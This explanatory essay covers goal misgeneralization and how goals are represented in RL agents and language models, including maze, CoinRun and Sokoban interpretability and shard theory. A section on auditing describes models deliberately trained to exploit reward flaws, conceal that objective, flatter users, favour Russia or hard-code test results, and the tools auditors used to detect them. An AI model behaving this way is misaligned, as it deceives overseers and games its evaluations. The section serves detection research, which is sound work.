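Under the matching law, a pigeon that gets 40 rewards from the left key and 20 from the right will make about two thirds of its pecks on the left. Systematic departures from the law are common, and a generalized version often fits better.

The law holds most consistently when returns diminish. *Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff* explains that in the usual experiment, each key's next reward becomes available after an interval and stays available until the animal collects it. Pecking one key faster therefore brings few extra rewards, and the neglected key is more likely to have a reward the longer the animal leaves it. Matching is then the best possible strategy or close to it.

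*Melioration and behavioral allocation* (Herrnstein and Vaughan, 1980) describes melioration, a process that could produce matching. An animal shifts towards whichever option currently yields more reward per choice, and stops shifting when both options yield the same. The matching law then holds, because an option chosen twice as often brings twice as many rewards. *Melioration as Rational Choice* (Sims, Neth and colleagues, 2013) calls melioration myopic because it ignores how present choices affect later rewards.

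Suppose x is the share of recent choices that went to the first option. It pays 6 − 4x per choice, and the second pays 2 + 2x. At x = 0.5, the payoffs are 4 and 3, so the animal shifts towards the first. At x = 0.8, they are 2.8 and 3.6, and it shifts back. It settles at x = 2/3, where both pay 3.33. But the average payoff is

x(6 − 4x) + (1 − x)(2 + 2x) = 2 + 6x − 6x²,

which is highest at x = 0.5, where it is 3.5. The animal passes up this better mix because each choice of the first option looks worth 4 at the time, and the damage to later payoffs doesn't count in the comparison.

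An artificial agent would do the same if its training credited each choice with only the immediate payoff. With two options, training would push the first one's score by x(1 − x) times the difference between the payoffs, which reaches zero at x = 2/3. An agent whose training also credited the effects on later payoffs would settle at x = 1/2 instead. Both are settling points because the diminishing payoff provides the restoring force in each case. If the first option's payoff dropped permanently to 5 − 4x, the short-sighted agent would settle at 1/2 instead of 2/3.

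Herrnstein and Prelec (1991), in *Melioration*, thought that people make these mistakes in decisions they spread over time, such as how often to exercise or how much to save, and can reliably end up worse off by their own preferences. Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues (1993), in *Utility Maximization and Melioration*, studied the problem in the laboratory. They paid volunteers to choose repeatedly between two options, and the speed or size of the payments depended on each volunteer's own recent choices. Vaughan (1981), in *Melioration, Matching, and Maximization*, tested melioration against rival explanations of matching in pigeons. When Bland and colleagues repeated that experiment in 2018, most of the birds' behaviour followed changes in the local payoffs, as melioration predicts.

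Whether an artificial agent meets diminishing returns depends on its task. The four-resource agent that Dulberg and colleagues built met them because each unit of a resource brought less reward as that resource's level approached 5. A language model that gets a reward of 1 for every correct answer doesn't, because a method that works brings as much reward the thousandth time as the first. The balance also needs continued learning. A pigeon keeps adjusting as the rewards change, but a model whose weights no longer change will keep choosing the first option two thirds of the time even after that option no longer brings any reward.

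## What happens to an agent's goals when its surroundings change?

Once training ends, an agent's weights stay fixed, so only a change in its surroundings can change what it pursues. When the cheese and the corner no longer lie in the same direction, a maze agent that stores the cheese as its goal should behave differently from one with two competing heuristics. Mini and colleagues looked for these differences in the real network behind the earlier maze example.

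### What the two accounts predict

Suppose an agent's only stored goal is the cheese, and it plans routes to reach it. In the real network's training, the cheese brought a reward of 10, and each step of delay multiplied its value by 0.999. Cheese 10 steps away is then worth 9.90 and cheese 50 steps away is worth 9.51, while an empty corner is worth nothing. This agent should head for the cheese from anywhere in the maze. If it also stored the corner as a goal, its choice could vary, but only with the number of steps to each, because only delay lowers their value. The straight-line distance to the cheese, ignoring walls, wouldn't matter.

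In a balance of heuristics, anything that activates a heuristic can affect the choice. Suppose the corner heuristic always bids 1 and the cheese heuristic bids 3e^(−d/10), where d is the straight-line distance to the cheese in squares. The probability of choosing the cheese is then 0.81 at 2 squares, 0.53 at 10 and 0.36 at 20. The probability changes smoothly with straight-line distance, which a planner would ignore.

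The accounts can also predict different amounts of effort. Under proportional control, an error signal for the distance to the cheese should pull the agent more strongly when the cheese is far away, whereas the pull of the cheese heuristic above weakens with distance. But discounting also makes distant rewards less attractive, so a weak pull at a distance is evidence against such an error signal, not against every kind of stored goal.

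A return to old behaviour is less informative. The agent will go to the corner again when the cheese is back there, but this doesn't prove that it has a defended goal, just as regaining weight on the old diet doesn't prove that the body defends a set weight. The maze network has no memory of earlier steps, so with fixed weights the same image always produces the same probabilities. The old behaviour could fail to return only if the agent had kept learning in the meantime.

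On either account, the mix of training levels should affect the outcome. If each agent ends up with one goal, training on more levels with the cheese away from the corner should lead more agents to seek cheese, but each agent should be consistent. If agents balance several heuristics, the mix should change the weights within each agent, and the same agent may go to the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others. An average over many agents could look the same in both cases, so researchers have to test agents individually.

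### The agents that ran past the coin

The CoinRun agents seemed to have a single wrong goal, reaching the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would run into it by accident. Their agents missed the coin less often than such an agent would, which might mean that it attracted them weakly. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper about a proposed remedy, describes a similar experiment in which the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may just have been better at avoiding monsters and lava, so the difference doesn't show that the coin attracted it.

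Langosco and colleagues also found that two parts of their agent, the policy and the critic, had learned different things. The critic, which the training method uses to predict future reward, predicted the most reward beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. To test whether the policy was aiming for the wall too, the researchers let the agent walk through it. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. The policy had apparently learned to move right rather than to reach the place where the coin used to be.

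In another of their games, the agent collected keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so collecting every key was a good habit. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect keys it couldn't use. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, at the top of the screen. A lasting change in the surroundings had made a useful habit wasteful without changing the agent. An agent guided by a balance of heuristics could behave this way, but so could one with a stored goal of collecting keys.

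For the maze experiments, Langosco and colleagues trained 15 networks. In training, the cheese was always in the top right-hand corner square for the first network, somewhere in the top right-hand 2 × 2 squares for the second, and so on up to 15 × 15. After training, the first network went to the corner and ignored cheese elsewhere. Mini and colleagues mostly studied the 5 × 5 network, which has 3.5 million parameters and takes an image of the whole maze as input. Its 15 convolutional layers apply the same small filters at every point of an image.

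The 5 × 5 network is a better test than the CoinRun agents. Turner pointed out in the comments on Mini and colleagues' original post that the agent can't earn the reward just by reaching the top right-hand region, because it still has to find the cheese there. If training selected the goal that earned the most reward, this network should seek cheese everywhere. Turner took its failure to do so as a refutation of that view of training. Another commenter doubted that anyone held the view in such a strong form, since it would also imply that networks just memorize their training data.

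### More than 5,000 forced choices

Mini and colleagues ran the network in 10,000 random mazes. They kept the 5,239 runs in which the cheese lay outside the training region and the path to it split off from the path to the corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these runs. In most of the others it headed for the corner, though in some mazes it went to neither. In one maze, it came within three squares of the cheese and then left for the corner.

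To test whether the outcome depended on the maze's layout, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, which uses the formula from the two-exit example to turn a weighted sum of features into a probability. They used three features: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these was greater. The table gives the regression's accuracy on mazes the researchers left out of the fitting.

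| Information used | Outcomes predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None (always predict the cheese) | 71.4% |
| All three distances | 82.4% |
| All except cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| All except steps from fork to cheese | 81.9% |
| All except straight line from fork to cheese | 81.7% |

The three distances together remove a little over a third of the baseline's errors. Other features of the maze may account for some of the rest, and some must be due to chance, because the agent picks its moves at random, weighted by their probabilities. The regression assumes that the agent's choices change smoothly, so it doesn't show that they do. Sharp thresholds that varied from maze to maze could give much the same result.

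The cheese's distance from the corner mattered most. In one maze, the agent made a four-square detour for cheese on its way to the corner. In another, where the cheese was farther from the corner, it wouldn't make a two-square detour. An agent that stored the cheese as a goal should have been more willing to make the shorter detour, even if it also valued the corner. A heuristic learned from rewards near the corner could easily respond more strongly to cheese there.

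When the researchers also edited mazes to lengthen the path to the cheese while keeping the straight-line distances the same, the agent became far less likely to go for the cheese. The cheese's pull therefore weakens as the path gets longer, which is the opposite of what an error signal would produce. A discount of 0.999 per step would explain only a very small part of this drop, and none of it if the cheese were the agent's only goal.

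The most direct test of whether the agent plans is whether the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese affects its choice, since only the number of steps determines how long it takes to reach the reward. Turner proposed looking for this effect before the project began, and straight-line distance helped predict the outcome even after the researchers controlled for path length. But the evidence is fragile. The two distances are closely correlated, and leaving out either one lowers accuracy by less than a percentage point. In a second set of runs, straight-line distance did not improve some of the predictions.

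The results were similar when Mini and colleagues repeated the regression for the networks from 3 × 3 to 15 × 15. Path length and the cheese's distance from the corner had the expected effect in all 13. Straight-line distance to the cheese had the expected effect in nine, no effect in three and the opposite effect in one. The effect of the cheese's distance from the corner is therefore much stronger evidence against a simple stored goal than the effect of its straight-line distance from the agent.

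### Eleven channels and one activation

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers called activations. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that track the cheese. In channel 55, for example, positive activations appear at the grid position that matches the cheese's location and move when the cheese moves.

To test what these channels do, the researchers ran the network on one maze, replacing the activations in the 11 channels with those from a different maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, the swap should not affect the agent's actions when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the agent's most probable action at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mainly carry the cheese's position, but they also carry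 some other information.

Another measure showed a smaller contrast. Averaged over every square in 30 mazes, the swaps changed the action probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese was in a random position and by 0.88% when it was in the same position. For 11 randomly chosen channels, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. The researchers had expected a clearer difference, but they noted that an average over all squares can hide large changes at a few important ones.

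The researchers could also steer the agent by changing just one of the 32,768 activations in a layer. Setting a single activation in channel 55 to 5.5 often drew the agent toward the matching place in the maze and away from the real cheese. The edit worked best for places near the path to the corner. Elsewhere the agent sometimes ignored it, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese.

To measure this, the researchers calculated the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the shortest path to each square. On 13 × 13 mazes with no cheese, this averaged 0.647 with the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 with a similar edit to all 11 channels. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit. The network must therefore contain other cheese-seeking circuits that the researchers hadn't found, so finding a few channels may not be enough to locate a goal.

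The agent's pull toward the cheese was partly separable from its pull toward the corner. The researchers measured how the cheese changed all the activations in the layer and called this difference the cheese vector. Subtracting it made the agent much less likely to choose the cheese. They made a similar vector for the corner by comparing mazes with and without a path to the extreme top right. Adding that vector drew the agent to the corner. Doing both at once produced both effects.

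This is roughly what we would expect if the cheese and the corner influenced the agent's choices separately. But in a plain weighted sum, adding a vector should have the opposite effect to subtracting it, yet adding the cheese vector didn't make the agent seek the cheese more, and subtracting the corner vector didn't make it seek the corner less.

### One goal and poor perception

An agent that sought only cheese might behave in much the same way if it often failed to detect where the cheese was. The cheese was always near the corner during training, so it would be sensible for the agent to go there when unsure. The agent might also detect cheese more reliably when the cheese was close by or in the region where it always appeared during training. Its choices would then vary with the same distances, even though its goal never changed.

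A commenter on Mini and colleagues' original post similarly suggested that channel 55 holds the agent's belief about where the cheese is and isn't part of its motivation. Turner replied that any motivation must consist of simpler parts that don't look like motivations, and counted the channel as one of these parts. Another reply was that different channels seem to encourage the agent to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions.

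The cheese vector gives the commenter's reading some support. Subtracting it often made the agent behave exactly as if there were no cheese. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of where it had been in the first maze, as if the subtraction hid that part of the maze. This would also explain why adding the vector did nothing, since the agent could already see the cheese. In a few mazes, however, subtracting the vector and removing the cheese led to different behaviour.

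*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy*, a later study of the same network, traced the problem to channels in the last convolutional layer. When channel 121 is highly active, the agent goes up. If the cheese is in the training region, this is almost always the right direction. If the cheese is elsewhere, the agent still goes up about 95% of the time, but this usually doesn't lead to the cheese. A "go right" channel behaves similarly. When it was highly active in mazes with the cheese outside the training region, the agent went right 98% of the time, but the cheese was to the right only 33% of the time.

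The study then tested channel 121 in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right-hand corner, where going up seldom helps. Setting the whole channel to zero raised the share of mazes in which the agent found the cheese from 40% to 52%. This result is compatible with the channel being a mistaken belief that the cheese is up, and also with the study's own hypothesis that the channel is one of many pushes that later layers add together.

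However, the agent receives the whole maze as input, its filters are the same everywhere, and the 11 channels register cheese well outside the training region. Any failure of perception would therefore have to come later, when the network turns the cheese's position into a direction. Consistent with this, *Exploring shard-like behavior*, a follow-up study, found that the cheese's proximity has most influence in the later layers. But a network that represents the cheese's position and responds to it only under some conditions is very close to what shard theory describes, so the two readings may partly describe the same computation.

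Some experiments could still distinguish a different goal from a mistaken belief. In CoinRun, an agent that wanted the coin and wrongly believed it was by the end wall should have stopped at the wall or gone back to it. Langosco and colleagues' agent went straight through. Nobody seems to have run an equivalent test on the maze agent, so poor perception remains a possible explanation of its behaviour. The maze study's evidence about internals also comes from one small network with fixed weights, so it can't show how the network's heuristics would change if it kept learning.

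### Changing the training

Small changes to the training levels can have large effects. Langosco and colleagues found that CoinRun agents pursued the coin much more reliably when 2% of training levels had it in a random place. In a replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization*, spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. The maze agents improved more gradually as the cheese region grew, and still used location as a guide until the region was quite large. Mini and colleagues found that cheese farther from the corner was less attractive even to the 15 × 15 network. This gradual change, with both tendencies present in the same agent, fits a shifting balance better than one goal replacing another.

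Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why ordinary training can leave the wrong goal in place. Suppose the best return in a level is 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 2% of training levels. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.02 on average by ignoring the cheese. Training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible average return may therefore produce this agent. Their theorem shows only that this can happen, but in CoinRun 2% was enough to make a large difference.

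Their remedy is to choose training levels by regret, the gap between the agent's return in a level and the best possible return there. While the agent ignores the cheese, regret is high in levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so an adversary that selects for high regret supplies more of them. As the agent improves, the adversary shifts to other levels. This gives training something like the restoring force that was missing when the cheese and corner heuristics always agreed, because the correction is stronger the more the agent fails.

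Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if a policy's worst-case regret is within some margin of the minimum, then on any mix of the available levels its average return is within the same margin of the best possible. The proof assumes that developers can generate levels where the two goals conflict and can reward the agent correctly in them. In grid-world experiments, training methods based on regret led to the wrong goal less often than ordinary training, but still did so sometimes.

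Other remedies act after ordinary training or add new parts to the agent. The one in *CoinRun* lets the agent keep learning in the new levels without reward information. In one example, this agent goes back for a coin, while the standard agent ignores the coin and jumps against the end wall. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that propose targets and evaluate them with a separate estimator. It suggests that the estimator could reject targets that come from misgeneralization, but the work was mainly about stopping agents from pursuing targets they can't reach.

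Brown and Young come closest to testing what happens when an agent keeps learning in new conditions. They trained 96 of their maze agents to reach one object and then a different one, and the agents kept some of their preferences from the first stage. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents' preference for that feature grew stronger, and their preference for the new feature grew much less than it otherwise would have. In such cases, swapping the order of the stages could change an agent's preferences considerably.

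They explain this with a model in which an object's value v is the sum of the weights of its features. In its simplest form, training on an object pushes the weights of that object's features by

(1 − τv) · σ(v) · (1 − σ(v)),

where σ(v), the two-exit formula with v as the lead, is the probability that the agent goes to the object when it is the only one in the maze. The constant τ represents a bonus for keeping choices uncertain. The push is positive when v is below 1/τ and negative when v is above it, so the object's value settles at 1/τ. But this restoring force acts only on the total. The weights that make up the total depend on where they started, and the weights of absent features don't change.

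Suppose τ is 0.25, so that the value settles at 4, and an agent with all its weights at zero trains on a red cross, then a black cross, then the red cross again. If each stage continues until the push disappears, the model gives these weights:

| Latest stage | Red | Black | Cross | Probability of choosing the red cross over the black one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.73 |
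| Red cross again | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.62 |

The red cross is worth 4 after both the first and last stages, so the agent would behave the same way in mazes with only a red cross. But it has kept some of its attraction to black, and its preference between the two crosses doesn't return to 0.88. In a real training run, the last stage would change the weights very slowly, because the push is tiny when the agent already goes to the red cross almost every time.

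Brown and Young fitted a version of this model in which some features can count for more than others and training on one feature can affect another. With one set of 57 fitted constants, it predicted the preferences of 298 agents better than the alternatives they tried, including one in which only the latest stage mattered. When they fitted it to agents with one stage of training, it predicted the preferences of agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents.

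The starting balance between features may also depend on details of the experiment. Brown and Young's agents mostly followed shape, whereas an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to reach a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line 89% of the time. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of objects. They also never returned an agent to its first object after the second, so whether its old preferences would come back is still untested.

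## Can a goal be found inside a network that stores none?

In the simplest model of body weight, a drive adds 7 kg a month and feedback removes a tenth of body weight a month, so a person's weight settles at 70 kg. The number 70 is not stored anywhere in the person's brain, but a physiologist could calculate it after measuring the drive and the feedback. If a network's heuristics balance in a similar way, researchers might find everything that determines its goal without finding a description of that goal.

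### Working out a level from its parts

Physiologists can estimate both quantities in real people without looking for a target. Hall (2023), in *Physiology of the Weight Loss Plateau*, describes how a treatment changes daily energy intake with the equation

ΔI = −P − kΔW,

where P is the treatment's push towards eating less, ΔW is the change in weight, and k is how much appetite rises for each kilogram lost. Hall fitted P and k to average weight curves from published trials. For people on a strict diet, P was 830 kcal a day and k was 82 kcal a day per kilogram. For people taking semaglutide, a drug that reduces appetite, P reached 1,300 and k was only 49.

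Weight loss stops when intake matches expenditure again. The body also burns about 25 kcal a day less for each kilogram lost, so this happens after a loss of roughly P / (k + 25). That gives 7.8 kg for the diet and 17.6 kg for the drug. With the same P but k still at 82, the drug would have produced a loss of only about 12 kg.

We can't tell from these numbers whether the brain stores a target. Hall measures changes from the starting weight, and the equation would be the same if the brain stored that weight. Hall also fits P and k to the same weights they are used to explain. Bar and colleagues come closer to a prediction, because they measured their two curves in separate phases of an experiment and then found where the curves crossed.

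Language models also produce a single answer from many small contributions. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Meta's Llama3-8B completes arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity during a different problem, and measured how much this changed the answer. About 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers, or 1.5% of each layer, were enough to produce most of the correct answers.

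Each of these neurons follows a crude rule. One is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Suppose, for simplicity, that it adds 1 to each of those scores, a second neuron adds 1 to every number ending in 8, and a third adds 1 to every number from 140 to 165. Only 158 gets all three points, so the model answers 158. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to heuristics of this general kind.

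Someone searching this model for the subtraction method taught in schools would not find it, but the researchers could still describe what activates each neuron, which answers it favours and how strongly, and how the contributions combine. For an agent, the equivalent would be a list of its heuristics, the features of the world that activate them, and how strongly each one influences the agent's choices. That list would be much harder to compile, because an agent can face far more situations than there are pairs of numbers below 1,000.

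Even a complete list might not be enough. In the earlier example of a maze agent with a hunger level, hunger settled at 0.33 when each piece of cheese reduced it by 0.2. If each piece reduces hunger by only 0.125, the agent has to choose cheese 80% of the time to keep its hunger steady, and hunger settles at 0.80. The network is the same in both cases, so nobody could predict where hunger settles from the network alone.

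### What would show that a goal is stored?

Changing an outcome by editing a variable doesn't prove that the variable is a goal. In the weight example, raising the feedback from 0.1 to 0.117 moves the settling point from 70 to 60 kg, although the feedback is not a goal.

Changing the surroundings after the edit is more informative. If richer food then raises the drive by 10%, the person with no set point goes from 60 to 66 kg. In the earlier version with a set point, lowering the set point to 60 kg brings weight down to 61 kg, and the richer food raises weight only to 61.7 kg. An edit to a stored goal should therefore have much the same effect in many contexts. If someone blocks the usual route to the new goal, the agent should look for another.

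Strong feedback without a target could hold a level just as tightly, so researchers would also need to find a computation that compares the stored variable with the current state and uses the difference to choose actions. A real goal could still fail the editing test if the network stored several copies of it and the researchers changed only one.

Researchers could also mistake a perception for a goal. Holding a match near a thermostat's sensor changes the room's temperature, just as turning the dial does, but only the dial sets the target. Mini and colleagues call the maze agent's cheese-tracking channels goal representations, partly because editing them can redirect the agent, but editing a sensor's reading would redirect the agent too.

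A stored goal would have to explain why the agent treats the cheese's position as a destination. If researchers found the part of the network responsible for this, they should be able to make the agent approach another object while the channels kept tracking the cheese. Until then, the channels are better evidence of a perception that heuristics use than of a stored goal. They could still supply a reference signal if a later layer compared the cheese's position with the agent's own, but the editing experiments don't show whether this happens.

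### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Researchers have found clearer internal plans in agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agents have no built-in model of the game. Their networks keep an internal state and update it several times before each move.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues tested in three steps whether such an agent plans. First, they trained probes, simple classifiers that take a network's activity as input, to predict where the agent would walk and which way it would push each box. Second, they tracked these predictions as the network updated its state. The predicted routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent sometimes replaced a route that turned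 out to be blocked.

Finally, the researchers edited the plans. In 200 levels, the agent could walk a short way or a long way to the boxes. They changed the network's activity to mark the short way as unused and the start of the long way as planned. The agent then solved 90% to 99% of the levels by the long way, depending on the layer edited, compared with about 30% after random edits. Similar edits to a box's route worked 56% to 81% of the time.

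The agent could also adapt its plans when walls appeared or disappeared, as we would expect if it stored a goal. But the researchers edited routes, which are only means of getting boxes onto targets, so their edits don't show where, or whether, the network stores that aim.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced the plans of a similar agent to particular weights. They found that 59 of its 96 channels carry planned routes. For example, high activity at a square in a "right" channel means a box there will go right. Some learned connections start routes next to boxes and targets, and others extend them. Walls produce negative activity, which spreads back along a blocked route and erases it.

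When two routes leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the slightly stronger one stays active. When the researchers removed the connections that cause this suppression, both routes stayed active. This competition resembles bidding between shards and happens repeatedly within a single decision, but it amplifies a small lead instead of restoring a balance.

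The agent also prefers short routes, presumably because it received a penalty of 0.1 for every step in training. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the activity in the route channels doesn't represent this penalty. Routes grow only a few squares per update, so a short one usually connects a box to a target before a long one does. Like the lake's depth of 5 metres, the preference results from the rates at which things happen. Once the researchers understood this, they could make the agent take the longer of two paths.

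Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless call the network a mesa-optimizer with a learned value function, because it builds plans and activity in the route channels determines which plans it keeps. The evidence for planning is strong, but it is less clear that the network stores and uses a representation of the aim of getting boxes onto targets. That aim may exist only in the connections that start routes at the targets. A fairly small network can therefore have plans that researchers can read and edit, and a preference that it doesn't store as a value.

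Being able to read a variable from a network doesn't mean that the variable controls behaviour. Arghal and colleagues instructed a language model to walk to a goal square on a grid. Their probes of the model's activity placed the square less than two squares from its true position on average, even on the largest grids. The researchers then replaced some of this activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. Replacing it in one layer didn't change the model's moves; only replacing it in all layers at once did.

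The model may keep copies of the position in many layers, or the probes may have read information that the model barely uses. Taufeeque and colleagues found that probes on Sokoban networks also pick up channels that merely correlate with the plan. Edits based on an earlier probe for the agent's movements produced a chosen move 21% of the time, while direct edits to the movement channels did so 53% of the time.

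### Finding objectives that training put there

Auditors have found hidden objectives in language models without determining how the models store them. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in how its trainers rewarded it, and to conceal this objective. They then asked four teams who didn't know the objective to investigate the model, and three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*.

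One technique from that audit has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. This can reveal things the model has learned not to mention as an assistant. It can work whether the objective is a single stored variable or a collection of habits, so the teams' success isn't evidence for either account over the other.

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which gave the model many texts to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read the model's internal activity helped with some models but never matched the best tools that used only text.

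The investigator's success depended heavily on how a model had acquired its behaviour. Some models learned from documents describing the behaviour, and others from conversations demonstrating it. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51% of runs on the easiest group of models, but in only 22% on those that learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing.

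Sometimes the investigator had a useful clue but couldn't interpret it. One model answered impossible programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results. A tool for reading its activity picked out features related to competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour. An auditor who found an agent's separate heuristics would have the same difficulty working out what they produce together.

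Comparing a model before and after training gives much higher success rates. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 language models given extra training on a narrow subject. They ran each model and its original version on the same unrelated web text and averaged the differences in activity over the first few words. They then translated the average difference into related words, and added it to the model's activity to see how its writing changed.

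In a model trained on false facts about baking, this brought up words such as "culinary" and turned unrelated answers into recipes. An AI investigator with these results identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. The best investigator without them did so for 39%, even though it could send ten times as many prompts. This is like detecting that someone is on a new diet, which is easier than finding out what determines their weight.

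Minder and colleagues warn that these models are poor stand-ins for ordinary ones. The traces seem to come from overfitting, because every training example shared a theme and the model could improve its predictions by always representing it. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the investigator could no longer reliably identify the subject. The broad training that turns a language model into a chat assistant left little or no detectable trace. A goal that developed gradually over varied training might therefore be much harder to find. Many of the narrowly trained models learned facts or a word game, so a readable trace of the training subject is not necessarily a trace of a goal.

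### Is the network the right place to look?

The LessWrong post *Why I'm bearish on mechanistic interpretability* argues that researchers are looking in the wrong place. It uses "shards" in a different sense from Pope and Turner, to mean fragments of the world, such as kings, merchants and mushrooms. We understand a king through dealings between farmers and bandits, and examining his molecules would tell us very little. Similarly, the post argues that the world leaves imprints on a network during training, but that there is no reason to expect them to gather in one place. It recommends studying how training data and companies' methods affect models, and what models do when people connect them to real things.

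Several readers replied that a concept doesn't have to be in one place for researchers to study it, and neuroscientists don't expect to find a thought in a single cell. The right description of a network might not match its individual neurons or layers. Others pointed to sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Anthropic had used them to find abstract features in one of its Claude models. The post's author answered that these are features of text, not of the world the text describes.

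Another reader accepted the argument about a network's weights but not about its activity. If many later computations depend on whether a certain situation holds, training should favour one shared feature that detects it over many incomplete copies. The Sokoban agent's route channels fit this reply well, though the maze agent's many cheese-tracking channels fit it less well.

These replies show that the post is too pessimistic about finding concepts and plans. But its author also pointed out that a language model's output is fed back in as input, and that researchers who study the network's internal computation usually leave out this loop. This objection is stronger when the question is what an agent pursues. In the hunger example, the settling level depends on how filling the cheese is, which is a fact outside the network.

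### When a search finds nothing

If auditors find no hidden goal, the model may have none, or their methods may have missed it. The success rates that Sheshadri and colleagues report show how much the choice of method and model matters. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and never raises a false alarm. If the auditor's method detects 87% of such behaviours, as the best tool did on the easiest models, finding nothing lowers the chance to 12%. If it detects only 22%, the chance is still 44%. Nobody knows the detection rate for behaviours that training produced by accident.

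If an agent's values are a balance among heuristics, a search might also correctly find no stored goal even though the agent consistently pursues something. An auditor who concluded from this that the agent has no goals would be making the same mistake as someone who failed to find the number 70 and predicted that the person's weight would wander.

The type of system also affects what auditors should do after a successful search. If they find a stored goal, they can edit it and check that the agent pursues the new goal in unfamiliar settings and around obstacles. If they find one heuristic among several, removing it may leave the others to control the agent's behavior. When researchers subtracted the maze agent's cheese vector, for example, the agent headed for the corner instead.

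For an agent of the second kind, auditors would need to estimate the strengths of the main heuristics and include feedback from its surroundings. They could then test the estimates by predicting the agent's choices in situations they hadn't used to make them, as Mini and colleagues did with mazes they had left out of their regression. They would have to repeat the test whenever the agent's surroundings changed, because the same heuristics could settle at a different point.

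## Do heuristics merge into one goal as agents become more capable?

The comparison with the lake holds only if an agent's heuristics stay separate. If a capable agent replaces them with one stored objective, it will resemble the thermostat instead, and auditors will have a goal to find and edit. Turner and some of shard theory's critics agree that something like this could happen but disagree about which motives would survive.

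### The cost of conflicting motives

An agent whose values change with its surroundings can defeat its own purposes. Suppose that at a juice stand it will give three cakes for one juice, because the sight of juice activates its juice heuristic, and that at a bakery it will give three juices for one cake. If it starts with ten of each and makes one trade in each place, it ends up with eight of each. It loses two more of each on every further round trip, so it does worse by the standards of both heuristics. An agent that can plan ahead can foresee these losses and prevent them by using the same exchange rate everywhere.

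In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), Turner imagines an AI that has learned to value diamonds because its trainers rewarded it for approaching them. One of its shards favours collecting diamonds and another favours looking at them. When a few diamonds are nearby, the looking shard might make the AI stop and miss a brief chance to collect 100 more elsewhere. If the AI collected the 100 first, it could still look at the nearby ones later, so both shards gain if it changes its policy. Turner calls this kind of agreement between shards a values handshake. By the end of the story, the AI has a single utility function that applies in every situation.

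A single utility function can include more than one goal. An agent that always exchanges juices and cakes at the same rate still values both. Avoiding losses requires a consistent rate but doesn't determine what it is. The losses stop whether the agent treats a juice as worth two cakes or half a cake, much as reward in the training mazes fixed the sum of two weights but not the difference between them. The rate would depend on how strongly each heuristic influenced the agent when it chose the rate. The agent would then store an objective that reflected the balance among its heuristics at that time.

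The pressure to be consistent is also weaker in situations that the agent doesn't expect to meet. Turner has said that many shard-based minds would probably end up maximizing something like a utility function, but that they wouldn't waste computation working out consistent choices for very unlikely situations. A reader in the same discussion asked why they wouldn't adopt an explicit utility function anyway, since it would also prevent conflicts in unforeseen situations. The answer depends on how much extra computation this would take. If Turner is right, an agent could be consistent in familiar surroundings and still fall back on its old, contextual heuristics after a distribution shift.

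### Reflection by shards

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted that the AI in Turner's story would still care about diamonds by the end. He argued that tasks that require an AI to think would also reward motives unrelated to diamonds, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Other motives might be close to caring about diamonds but not the same, such as a liking for glittering things. What the AI cared about after examining all these motives could depend heavily on how it resolved the conflicts between them. Soares gave the example of a person who loves mocking a rival group but feels slightly uneasy about it. After thinking it over, the person may side with the unease even though the enjoyment is stronger.

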